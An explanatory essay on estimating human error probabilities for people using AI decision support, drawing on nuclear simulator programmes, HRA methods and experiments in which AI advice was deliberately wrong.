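# Where human error rates for AI-assisted decisions can come from: simulators, experiments, clinical studies and operating records

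## What number is needed, and why do existing tables not supply it?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment in which analysts identify possible human failures and assign them probabilities. It began in nuclear weapons assembly, moved into nuclear power, and is now also used in air traffic control and the oil industry. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails a defined task in a defined context.

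AI decision support complicates that quantity. The term covers any system that gives a person an alert, classification, diagnosis or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples include software that marks a suspicious patch on a scan and a language model that suggests to a control-room operator what has gone wrong in the plant. The person keeps the decision partly to catch the system's mistakes. A safety analyst who wants to take credit for that check has to estimate how often it fails, and the published tables of HEPs are a poor source for that estimate.

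### Errors over opportunities

The usual definition of a human error probability (HEP) comes from a handbook that Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The handbook's 1980 draft defines an HEP as the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of opportunities they had to make it.

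Swain and Guttmann mention an operator who works the wrong control because it is close to the right one and has a very similar label. Suppose operators reach for the right control 2,000 times and on 6 of those occasions work its neighbour instead. The human error probability (HEP) is then 6/2,000, or 0.003. Counting shifts instead of reaches would give a different figure from the same six errors, so the denominator needs to be chosen as carefully as the errors are counted.

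Swain and Guttmann define an error as any action outside the limits that the system tolerates, regardless of blame or outcome. Spilling a cup of coffee counts even if the coffee lands on the floor and misses the control board. By the same rule, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis has erred even if the patient recovers. Analysts also distinguish errors of omission, failing to take a needed action, from errors of commission, taking a wrong one. Bad advice can readily lead to needless extra actions, which Swain and Guttmann concede their handbook's method handles worst because no analyst can foresee them all.

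Analysts then combine single HEPs. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), gives the example of a crew that must restore signal power, restore control power and close at least one of two valves. The two power steps and the first valve each have an HEP of 0.01, but the second valve has an HEP of 0.5. The chance of missing both valves is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the chance of failing the whole task is about 0.025. The 0.5 makes sense if whatever led the crew to miss the first valve will often lead them to miss the second. With 0.01 for each valve, the chance of missing both would have been fifty times lower.

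THERP calls that 0.5 a conditional HEP. A person's check of an AI system corresponds to the second valve, so the analyst needs to know how often the check fails given that the system has already failed.

### Where the tables came from

A generic estimate is an HEP that an analyst takes from a published method instead of measuring it on the task at hand. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces the oldest of these estimates to the 1960s, when Swain and colleagues at Sandia Laboratories collected performance data, mainly on the assembly of nuclear weapons. Swain had applied the method to nuclear power by 1975, and the final handbook appeared in 1983. Serious events at nuclear plants are rare, so analysts used expert judgement where data were missing. The handbook lets analysts use an HEP from another task if the two tasks demand similar behaviour. In HEART,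 a method from 1986, the analyst also matches the task to a predefined one, then adjusts its HEP for conditions that make error more likely. Databases of operating events and simulator sessions came later, but the NRC still used a structured panel of experts to obtain the HEPs for IDHEAS, a recent method for plants operating at power. Those HEPs apply to control-room crews who have trained together in fixed team roles.

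The resulting figures have wide ranges. Boring puts the nominal HEP for skilled actions at around 0.001 to 0.01, and a typical THERP entry is 0.01, with bounds of 0.002 and 0.02. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limits.

Most of these numbers concern people reading displays, following procedures, and operating or calibrating equipment without AI advice. Deciding whether to believe a fluent and usually correct recommendation is a different behaviour, so applying these numbers to it is doubtful under the handbook's test of similarity.

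### One number becomes two

Let w be the chance that the advice is wrong, a the person's error rate under wrong advice, and r the error rate under correct advice. Both rates count the person's final decision. Then:

P(error) = w·a + (1 − w)·r

If w = 0.05, a = 0.4 and r = 0.02, then in 1,000 cases the advice is wrong 50 times, and the person errs in 20 of those. The advice is right 950 times, and the person errs in 19 of those. That makes 39 errors, a rate of 0.039, and about half of them come from the 5% of cases where the advice is wrong.

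Now suppose the same person errs in 10% of cases when working alone. The aid has cut the overall rate by more than half. It has also produced someone who errs four times as often as before whenever the advice fails. On these figures the aid remains worth having on average until it is wrong about 21% of the time. (The factor of four assumes that the system fails on cases of ordinary difficulty. If it fails mostly on hard cases, the unaided person would have struggled there too, and the fair comparison is with unaided performance on those same cases.)

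*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians that shows the same pattern. Accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it to 11.3 points below the baseline.

An analyst who wants to credit the human check needs w·a, the rate at which wrong advice gets through, which is 0.02 here. If the analyst instead took 0.01 from a table as the chance of missing a fault, they would get 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is too low by a factor of 40.

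The analyst also cannot treat a as a fixed trait of the person, because a value measured with one system may not hold for a more accurate one. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which users of an aid that is nearly always right learn that checking is seldom worth the trouble. People can therefore check a better system less carefully. If w fell from 0.05 to 0.01 while a rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the rate of wrong advice getting through would fall from 0.02 to 0.008. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 5 if a had stayed the same.

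The formula should also count a system's failure to raise a needed alert as wrong advice, because users treat the absence of an alert as information. Stein links these failures to errors of omission, and wrong recommendations to errors of commission. The two can have very different rates. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong-advice cases above are missing alerts and 10 are false alarms, and that the person fails to notice the problem in 19 of the 40 and acts on 1 of the 10. The combined error rate is still 0.4, but the rate is 0.475 for missing alerts and 0.1 for false alarms. An analyst who looked only at cases where the system raised an alert would find the 0.1 rate and conclude that the human check works well.

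### Do AI systems need new data?

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, doubts that AI changes much for HRA. Bye works on the Halden project, a long-running nuclear safety programme in Norway under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Bye accepts that digital controls and automation may create new failure modes that analysts must account for. Asked whether AI will add more, Bye answers "Maybe not", because the human's role towards the technology matters rather than how engineers implemented it. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so in Bye's view analysts can go on using them.

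There is a lot of truth in this, because operators trusted instruments that gave false readings and ignored real alarms long before control rooms had language models.

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, agree that analysts could fit AI into existing methods. SPAR-H, a widely used method, already has a performance shaping factor (a feature of the context that raises or lowers the HEP) for the human-machine interface, including the adequacy of software. But they object to the values, which nobody set with AI systems in mind, and would prefer new task types and new context factors. The two-rate formula shows the problem with the existing factor, because a good rating for the software lowers the HEP on every occasion, even when the software is wrong and its polish makes the error more persuasive.

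Hildebrandt (2026), a colleague at Bye's institute, goes further in *Nuclear AI Wiki*, a knowledge base drawn from six reports. It examines SPAR-H, a version of IDHEAS called IDHEAS-ECA, and ATHEANA, a method for finding contexts that push people into error. *Report 5* concludes that all three need extending. The new danger is that a recommendation can make the wrong action look right to the operator. If that is correct, the data behind the tables do not cover wrong but plausible advice.

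The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Bye is discussing kinds of failure and an HEP is a frequency. "Operator follows a false indication" can be an old failure mode and still have an unknown probability when the indication comes with a well-written explanation. Bye's paper also gives a reason to expect different numbers, which is that language models can hallucinate, whereas conventional machine-learning systems can give the same output for the same input. This suggests that the methods still apply but the numbers need checking. Comparing *a* for AI advice with *a* for older automation of equal reliability would settle the matter. If the two matched, decades of automation experiments could serve as data.

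### What recent studies used instead

Studies that apply HRA to people working with AI need a human error rate, and the recent ones have not based it on observed responses to wrong AI advice.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant for digital nuclear control rooms that restricts its own recommendations when the operator's estimated human error probability (HEP) gets too high. A language model calculates the HEP from the IDHEAS framework. Estimates of timing and likely confusion come from a simulated operator rather than a person. The simulation runs on ACT-R, a computational model of human cognition.

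Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, analyse the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 as a case of humans working with AI. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to data from a faulty sensor. They take base probabilities of human error, and the multipliers that adjust them, from a 2025 model by Levine that synthesises earlier human reliability analysis (HRA) resources. For example, they raise the probability of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008 to account for high stress and degraded attention. They leave the AI's failure modes, and the probabilities of those failures, to future work.

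Another shortcut is to assume that human and machine fail roughly independently. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%, and multiplies their miss rates to get a joint failure rate of 6%. This sets a at the person's unaided miss rate of 0.2, which assumes that people look just as hard when the AI has flagged nothing. It also sets r at zero. With a = 0.4 the joint rate would be 12%, and with a = 0.67 it would be about 20%, no better than the person alone.

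The same paper cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, but an overall rate is not enough to determine a. If the advice was wrong 5% of the time, an overall rate of 12% is consistent with either a = 0.4 and r of about 0.105, or a = 0.9 and r of about 0.079.

The *Human Reliability Analysis* page of Hildebrandt's Nuclear AI Wiki states that no empirical error rates exist for people using language-model advice in nuclear work, and that all its own values are illustrative. The wiki's *PSA Integration* page sets out four branches, for right or wrong advice that the operator follows or overrides, and recommends pessimistic values until data are available. It treats overriding wrong advice as a success, which is optimistic, because an operator can reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another.

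A pessimistic assumption can partly substitute for data. In the worked example, a person who accepted every piece of wrong advice (a = 1) would err in 6.9% of cases, against 10% unaided, so the aid passes on average. But a = 1 means that the human check catches none of the aid's errors, and an analyst who wants to claim that it catches some needs evidence.

### Five questions for any source

Simulators, experiments, hospitals, cars and aircraft all produce figures that resemble a or r. Whether a figure can be used in place of a or r depends on the answers to five questions.

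1. What counts as an error? Stein cites clinical studies in which 6 to 11% of cases were switches from a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice. That figure leaves out everyone who was wrong to begin with and stayed wrong.

2. What counts as an opportunity? It might be every case, every alert, every hour of driving or every flight. A count of alerts has no place for the alert that never came.

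3. Does anyone know whether the advice was correct? Without that knowledge nobody can sort the cases into those that bear on a and those that bear on r, and all that remains is an overall error rate or a record of how often people disagreed with the system.

4. Who were the people? A licensed control-room crew, a junior doctor and a paid online volunteer bring different knowledge to the same screen, and have different things to lose.

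5. How close were the conditions to real work? Time pressure and competing tasks matter here, and so does recent experience of the system. A participant who has just seen the aid fail three times in ten trials will watch it more closely than an operator who last saw it fail in the spring.

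## What do nuclear simulator programmes measure?

Nuclear operators train in full-scope simulators, which are replica control rooms connected to a computer model of the whole plant. Simulators are useful for estimating error rates because licensed crews face accidents in them that hardly ever happen in a real plant. Instructors can also give the same accident to one crew after another, so the number of opportunities for error is known.

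To get a human error probability (HEP) from a simulator, researchers choose an accident, define a task within it and the point at which a crew has failed that task, run the accident with as many crews as they can get, and divide the number of failures by the number of attempts. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the accident and defining failure.

### Scripted accidents at Halden

HAMMLAB, the Halden Human-Machine Laboratory, is the research simulator of the Halden project, where Bye works. The project's reactor closed in 2018, but HAMMLAB uses simulated plants and the human-factors programme continues. HAMMLAB's best-known experiment for human reliability analysis (HRA) used 14 licensed crews from one plant. Thirteen teams of analysts used the main HRA methods to predict how the crews would perform, and the staff who scored the crews did not see the predictions. *The International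 HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) gives the full account.

Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a hard version. In one, a tube ruptures inside a steam generator and reactor coolant leaks into the steam circuit. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally point to the leak have failed. In the other accident, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew cannot restore it, they must start "bleed and feed", cooling the reactor by letting coolant out through relief valves while pumping fresh water in. In the hard version, the water-level readings on two of the three generators are wrong.

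Under one failure criterion, crews had 25 minutes from the rupture to identify and isolate the leaking generator. A plant's risk assessment would more likely define failure by a physical event, such as the generator overfilling. The researchers wanted something they could observe in a session of one or two hours, so they took some time limits from what trainers expect of crews. They concede that this can make the definition of failure somewhat artificial, since a crew that finishes in the 26th minute fails without having damaged anything.

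According to the NRC's summary, every crew isolated the generator in time when the radiation readings worked, but 7 of the 14 failed to when the readings were missing. In the loss-of-feedwater scenario, simulator problems left ten crews to analyse. All ten started bleed and feed in time in the easy version. In the hard version, seven let the generators boil dry before starting it, though all seven started before the estimated onset of core damage. The crews could have worked out the true water levels from trends on the screens, but they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater and did not stop to think about the levels.

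A smaller comparison within the hard tube-rupture scenario comes closer to what an analyst of AI advice needs. A relief valve was stuck slightly open, and crews had five minutes to order a backup valve closed. The display correctly showed the relief valve as open to seven crews, none of which failed, and wrongly showed it as closed to the other seven. The researchers ranked the version with the wrong display as the hardest of the nine tube-rupture tasks, above the one that half of the crews had failed. Because the fault and the time limit were the same for both groups and only the display's accuracy differed, this is the right design for measuring error rates under correct and wrong advice. However, a valve indicator gives no diagnosis or reasons, and seven crews per group is very few.

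The study has too few crews to estimate error rates precisely. When none of 14 crews fails a task, the NRC's Bayesian calculation gives a 90% interval of 0.0001 to 0.13 for the human error probability (HEP), so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 are both consistent with the data.

### How well did the analysts predict the crews?

The study tested HRA methods, and its results should worry anyone who plans to take an HEP for AI-assisted work from one of them. Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest differed by up to a factor of 100 for the tube ruptures and by about 10 for the loss of feedwater. Many analysts gave the hardest tasks too low an HEP. No method was consistently cautious, so an analyst cannot use any of them as a safe upper bound.

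The analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. Most used THERP's rule that one failure makes the next more likely, so they expected crews that had missed the first chance to start bleed and feed to miss the second as well. None of those crews missed the second chance. The NRC suggests that new information and changing plant conditions can outweigh the effect of the first failure. A crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI may therefore still drop it when the plant doesn't respond as the diagnosis implies.

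A follow-up, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), used a training simulator at an American plant. It compared the performance of four licensed crews in three scenarios with predictions from nine teams of analysts. The nine teams shared four methods, so the study could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The teams visited the plant and interviewed trainers, which the earlier teams could not do, and their predictions were closer together, though they still disagreed significantly. Some of the agreement was accidental, because teams using the same method sometimes reached similar HEPs while disagreeing about whether the danger lay in diagnosing the problem or in carrying out the response.

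That kind of agreement does not help an analyst who wants to add an AI adviser. If the adviser affects only diagnosis, the analyst needs to know how much of the HEP comes from diagnosis. Forester and colleagues conclude that the methods most need better ways to identify how crews fail when thinking through a complex situation. Their crew data could not supply the missing rates because each task was attempted only four times, so a single failure changes the observed rate by 25 percentage points.

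### SACADA: scoring ordinary training

Experiments with a few crews cannot provide enough data for a table of human error probabilities (HEPs), so two national programmes collect data from crews' routine training. The NRC developed SACADA, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application, for plants to use. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) explains how to estimate HEPs from SACADA records.

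The unit of data is a "training objective element", something trainers expect the crew to do in response to a malfunction. One tube-rupture exercise with a stuck-open valve has 14, including reporting the alarms to the supervisor, identifying the ruptured generator, isolating the valve and choosing the right target temperature for cooling down. Plant staff judge whether the crew met each expectation. An element can cover a single instruction or several steps of a procedure, depending on what the trainers want to emphasise, so the size of an "opportunity" varies between exercises.

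Each element also belongs to one of four cognitive types (detecting, understanding, deciding or acting), and the staff record the state of each performance shaping factor. Workload, for example, can be normal, involve concurrent demands or involve multiple concurrent demands. The states of all the factors combine into between 60,000 and 3 million possible contexts, depending on the cognitive type. Even 30,000 scored elements of one type would average at most one for every two contexts, far too few to calculate a rate for each.

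Analysts therefore pool contexts that they consider similar, and Kim and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Azarm and colleagues start from the exact context and gradually widen the search, accepting another context if its HEP has a similar mean and its 90% interval covers most of the original one. However, a context with hardly any data has an interval so wide that it covers almost anything, so only the comparison of means can prevent it from being pooled with a very different context. Kim's co-author Chang relies more on expert judgement but starts with a strict rule that two contexts are never similar if a factor is at its worst level in only one of them. Nelson and colleagues use a Bayesian network, in which an analyst's prior estimate fills the gaps.

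If someone added AI advice to the scheme as a factor with the levels "correct", "none" and "wrong", wrong advice would be the worst level. Under Chang's rule, the analyst could not pool any existing records with it and would need new data.

The last step is to combine the HEPs for all the elements the crew must get right. If three elements have HEPs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, the chance of failing at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995), or about 0.035. This formula assumes that the failures are independent. If the same crews tend to fail several elements, it overestimates the chance of failing at least one.

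### HuREX: coding the recordings

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) runs the HuREX programme (Human Reliability data Extraction), in which experts in plant operation and human reliability analysis (HRA) review recordings of training sessions and logs of alarms, plant readings and operator actions. They divide what the crew did into 22 types of task, such as checking an indicator, moving to another procedure or adjusting a valve. They also distinguish "unsafe acts", which could affect plant safety, from harmless departures from procedure.

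*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) gives the figures KAERI collected from 2017 to 2019 in 165 sessions in the fully digital control room of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor. The table shows some of the task types, with omissions and wrong actions added together.

| Task | Opportunities | Errors | Errors per opportunity |
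|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the state of an indicator | 9,572 | 19 | 0.002 |
| Comparing a reading with a limit | 6,930 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Working a simple on/off control | 2,762 | 37 | 0.013 |
| Controlling a changing process by hand | 556 | 29 | 0.052 |
| Identifying the overall state of the plant | 197 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Diagnosing a fault | 12 | 0 | – |
| Predicting what will happen | 4 | 0 | – |

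These data are excellent for instrument reading. Licensed operators checked an indicator almost ten thousand times and got it wrong about once in 500. But operators hardly need a language model for simple checks, such as whether a valve is closed. An AI adviser would be most useful for diagnosis, for which the database has 12 opportunities for error and no errors. Park and colleagues calculate a 90% range of 0.0002 to 0.145 for the probability of human error in diagnosis.

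The number is probably small because emergency procedures break diagnosis up into checks. The crew reads a level, compares it with a limit and follows the instruction to the next page. HuREX records each of these steps as a separate task and counts only an open discussion of what has gone wrong as diagnosis. Zero errors in 12 does not show that crews are good at diagnosis, since half of the Halden crews failed to find and isolate the leaking generator in time once the radiation readings had gone.

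The HuREX error counts include mistakes that crews later corrected. In the digital control rooms, crews recovered 15 of the 27 errors in gathering information, but only 10 of the 77 errors in carrying out actions. An error rate for the final decision has to allow for these recoveries. For example, applying the recovery rate for information gathering to the indicator checks lowers their error rate from 0.002 to about 0.0009. In interpreting the situation, the category that includes diagnosis, crews in the digital rooms made one error and did not recover it. Crews in the older analogue rooms recovered 2 of 8 interpretation errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that errors become harder to recover the closer a task is to decision-making. If so, the rest of the crew would be a less reliable check on a colleague who has accepted a wrong AI diagnosis, but nine interpretation errors are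 weak evidence for this pattern.

### How much of this concerns automated support?

The digital control room in the HuREX data already supports its operators with an advanced alarm system and computerised procedures, which present the steps on a screen. In that sense, all 165 sessions record people working with automated help. But the help was working in nearly all of them, so the figures mainly reflect the error rate when the support is correct.

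In 11 sessions the computerised procedure system failed during a tube rupture. These sessions test whether a crew can manage without an aid, when the crew can easily notice that the aid is gone. An analyst crediting a human check of AI support needs data on a different kind of failure, in which the system shows the wrong procedure, correctly formatted, and the crew has no obvious reason to doubt it.

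Another 11 sessions may be more relevant because they resemble an AI system failing to raise an alert. In these sessions, the secondary radiation detectors failed during a tube rupture, much as in the hard Halden scenario, so an alarm that should have gone off did not. However, Park and colleagues add up errors by task type across all the scenarios, so their totals don't give a separate error rate for these sessions.

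Kim and colleagues assume that the event under analysis has the same procedures and human-machine interface as the room where the data came from. If it does not, the analyst must assess how the difference affects reliability and adjust the human error probability (HEP). An AI adviser changes the interface and may in effect change the procedure too, so the HuREX figures can serve as a baseline for unaided reading and switching but not for decisions that the adviser influences.

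### Experiments on automation that fails

Researchers at Halden have studied how operators work with automation. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, summarise a 2010 experiment in which Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau compared a control-room interface that showed what the automation was doing with one that did not. Operators with the more transparent interface understood the situation better and trusted the automation more. Their overall performance was no better, and they were worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they had too much to watch. An AI system's explanations may likewise not make people better at catching its mistakes. Skjerve and Skraaning had earlier questioned how reliably operators judge whether automation is trustworthy. Such findings help an analyst decide which conditions to worry about, but a change in awareness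 or trust cannot be converted into a number of errors per opportunity.

The NRC's own Human Performance Test Facility comes closer to the required count. Its researchers adapted a simulator for people without nuclear training and removed the physics model so that every participant would see the same events. The participant plays one reactor operator, and two researchers play the rest of the crew from a script.

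In the first of two experiments, Watkins and colleagues compared two levels of automation. Under "management by consent", the automation waits for the person to approve each action. Under "management by exception", it goes ahead unless the person intervenes. In some conditions, participants found management by exception more demanding, perhaps because they had to track how long they had left to object, although they also responded faster in some tasks. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two levels. Across both experiments, people who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance.

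The second experiment matters most here because the researchers designed the automation to give some wrong answers. The participants were 31 novices with an average age of about 22, who received course credit. Each worked through two scenarios of 45 steps under management by consent. At each step the automation offered an evaluation, such as "the valve is shut", which the participant had to approve or reject. Six of the 45 evaluations were wrong. The researchers had told participants that the system was highly reliable but not perfect.

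For some types of step, the scoring separates the two error rates. In the checking steps, for example, rejecting a correct evaluation and approving a wrong one count as different kinds of error. Four of the six wrong evaluations in each scenario were on steps where the researchers defined approving a wrong answer as an error. With 31 people and two scenarios, there were at most 248 opportunities for this error, and somewhat fewer because not everyone finished both scenarios. HuREX's published totals include nothing comparable.

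Error rates from this experiment would be hard to apply to a control room, for several reasons. Participants met a wrong answer about once every seven or eight steps, often enough to keep them alert. Some of the wrong answers were also easy to catch. In the power-change steps, participants only had to check whether the rate of change proposed by the automation was above 50 megawatts a minute. An operator judging a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would have no such limit to check it against. Participants had also learned the plant that same day, so they had little knowledge of their own to help them judge the automation's answers.

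One published measure is also easy to mistake for the rate at which people accept advice. Watkins and colleagues define "automation dependence" as the share of steps on which the participant followed the automation's recommendation. For checking steps, however, their formula adds correct approvals to correct rejections and divides by 17, the number of steps, which measures accuracy. Two of the 17 evaluations were wrong, so a participant who approved everything would score 15/17, or 88%, despite following the automation every time. A participant who caught both errors and approved the rest would score 100% and appear more dependent, despite following the automation less often.

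### Does working automation cause errors?

An aid can also cause errors while it is working correctly. Park and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, looked for this effect in data from Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that one person can run. Students and licensed operators had started up the simulated reactor in three ways: with everything automatic, with manual control of the rods that regulate the reaction, and with manual control of the feedwater. The researchers classified each automation-related task as automated or manual and recorded whether the participant had made an error on it. They then tested whether errors were associated with automation.

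Errors by students were about 4.1 times as likely on automated tasks. For operators, the estimate was 1.7, which was not statistically significant. While the rods moved, participants were supposed to keep the core temperature below 399°C by opening bypass valves. Many students started the automatic control and stopped watching the temperature, so they made errors in the temperature task even though the automation worked correctly.

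Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may cancel the effect, but their data do not establish this. Each scenario had 15 operators, and the multiplier of 1.7, which could be due to chance, is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. Even for the students, the correlations were very weak (0.094, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the researchers used a lenient threshold for significance, a 10% chance of a false positive. The result could reasonably lead an analyst to look for neglected tasks around an AI system, but it does not justify multiplying a licensed crew's HEP by 4.1. That multiplier would also be misapplied there, because the analysis did not examine cases where the automation was wrong.

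### IDHEAS-DATA

The NRC commissioned the Idaho analysis to get data for IDHEAS-ECA, the version of its IDHEAS method that it uses to assess events and plant conditions. It asked specifically about automation and about operators checking their own and each other's work. The NRC collects broader evidence for the IDHEAS methods in IDHEAS-DATA, whose 2025 edition is RIL 2025-01. IDHEAS-DATA draws on nuclear operations, simulators and research from other fields, and sorts error data by the kind of mental task that failed and the factors that made failure more likely.

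That organisation suits an analyst who wants to know how much a confusing display or a second simultaneous task raises an HEP. The IDHEAS framework accounts for automation largely through such factors, for example how well people can understand what a system is doing. But such a factor, like the software rating in SPAR-H, does not separate the occasions when an aid is right from those when it is wrong. Data on automation can only do that if the original experimenters recorded whether the aid was right on each occasion.

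### How far can simulator figures be trusted?

Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and the NRC accepts that stress may be missing and that role-play simplifies the world outside the control room. At Halden, one expert in the gallery played the field operators, the safety engineer and the plant's management over the telephone. The crews had three people each, fewer than in a real emergency, and they worked at computer screens although their home plant had conventional panels. Short staffing and an unfamiliar interface probably raised the error rate. The missing stress may have lowered it, and there is no way to tell from the data which effect was larger. The NRC counts these problems among the reasons why analysts should not simply copy simulator failure rates into a risk assessment.

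Halden's researchers made the task artificially difficult by hiding key readings, because they wanted to see crews struggle. The 7 failures in 14 therefore estimate how often crews fail when the radiation readings are missing, not how often they mishandle ruptured tubes in general. An analyst needs this kind of conditional rate for wrong AI advice, and deliberately causing the condition is the only practical way to get enough cases. But the difficulty has to be representative. Suppose half of an AI system's mistakes are obvious and crews miss 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and crews miss 50%. The error rate under wrong advice is then 27.5%. An experimenter who tested only the subtle mistakes, because they make for a more interesting session, would report 50%.

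The bias that should concern analysts most is that crews enter a simulator knowing something is about to break. A crew at Halden went through four accidents in three days, whereas a crew at a plant may go for years without one. Stein's account of learned carelessness implies that people check an aid less carefully the longer it has been right. If so, crews will be most suspicious during a short simulator session, and the error rate measured under wrong advice would be too low. Running more crews through the same session would not correct this.

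Some of the missing figures may already exist. According to Kim and colleagues, the HuREX data table for the APR-1400 has about 45,000 rows, one for each small task, and one column records whether the scenario included a failed indicator. A researcher with access to the rows could compare licensed crews' error rates with and without a failed instrument for each type of task. But the data come from plants' own training records, and Kim and colleagues note that getting permission to use such data can be tedious. Outsiders mostly have to work from published totals, which combine sessions with and without failed instruments.

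## What do experiments with deliberately wrong advice show?

Experimenters who write the advice themselves know the right answer to every case and exactly when each person received wrong advice, so they can count both errors and opportunities for error. Suppose 50 people each judge 20 cases, and the advice is wrong in 4 of them. That gives 200 decisions made with wrong advice. If 70 of those decisions are wrong, the error rate under wrong advice, a, is 0.35. The other 800 decisions give the error rate under correct advice, r, in the same way.

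Giving people deliberately wrong advice is the most direct way to measure a. But researchers often publish a different figure from these experiments, and what that figure means depends on when they showed the advice and how often they made it wrong.

### Changed answers and wrong answers

Some experimenters show the advice together with the case, while others ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let people change their minds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an answer-first experiment in which cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft by matching them against a guide. The researchers recorded "automation bias" when someone changed their first answer to match wrong advice. The 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials.

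Like the switching rates that Stein cites, this figure leaves out people who were wrong from the start, so it will usually be lower than a. Suppose that in 100 cases with wrong advice, people's first answers are right in 80. They then switch to the wrong answer in 16 of those 80 and stay wrong in the other 20. The researchers would record 16 instances of automation bias, but a is 0.36. The figure will also be lower if its denominator includes trials without wrong advice. If wrong advice appeared in only a third of the trials behind a figure of 9%, people followed it 27% of the times they saw it.

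An answer-first experiment can still yield an HEP if the researchers publish the final answers for the trials with wrong advice. That HEP applies to workplaces where people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Someone who sees the case and the recommendation together may never form an independent opinion, and could be easier to mislead.

The aircraft experiment also covers only errors of commission, a limitation its researchers acknowledge. No participant had to notice when a system failed to raise an alert.

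### Baselines

An analyst can calculate *a* without knowing how people perform unaided, but needs that baseline to work out how many of the errors the advice caused. In the example above, people would have been wrong in 20 of the 100 cases anyway, so the advice caused 16 of the 36 errors.

The aircraft researchers got their baseline from a control condition in which people identified aircraft without advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, had the same people work through some cases with AI support and others without it. This removes differences between individuals from the comparison, so the experimenter needs fewer participants. However, a person's first judgment of a case affects any second judgment of it, so the experimenter has to rotate the cases between conditions.

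The emergency experiment shows especially clearly why the baseline needs to come from the same cases as the wrong advice. The researchers wanted the system's mistakes to look realistic, so they put them on treatments that a statistical model rated as borderline. People are likely to err more on those treatments even without advice.

### One failure or several

The same researchers wanted the system to be wrong often enough for them to measure over-reliance, but not so often that participants stopped trusting it. They chose 75% accuracy because earlier experimenters had used it. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), an experiment with augmented-reality displays, also used an average of 75%, but with suggestions of varying quality. Each participant had eight trials with AI suggestions, of which five were the best choice, two were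 second-rate and one was the worst available. Each participant therefore had three opportunities to err under wrong advice if a second-rate choice counts as an error, or one if only the worst choice counts.

Several failures per person are easier to collect, but they provide less information than the same number of failures spread over more people, because a trusting participant will tend to accept all of them. The usual correction divides the number of opportunities by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of failures per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses. With four failures each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the 200 opportunities in the opening example are equivalent to about 80 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the reported interval too narrow.

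### The Ohio State nursing study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University ran one of the larger experiments of this kind, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

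Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. Across the cases, the algorithm's predictions ranged from good to badly misleading. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

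*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The percentages describe changes in how well participants' concern separated emergencies from non-emergencies, so a fall can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI their average concern is 7 for emergencies and 3 for non-emergencies, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, while a 100% deterioration reduces it from 4 to zero. At 120%, participants are slightly more concerned about the non-emergencies than the emergencies.

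Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect on performance. A follow-up analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and the researchers do not attribute the result to lack of effort.

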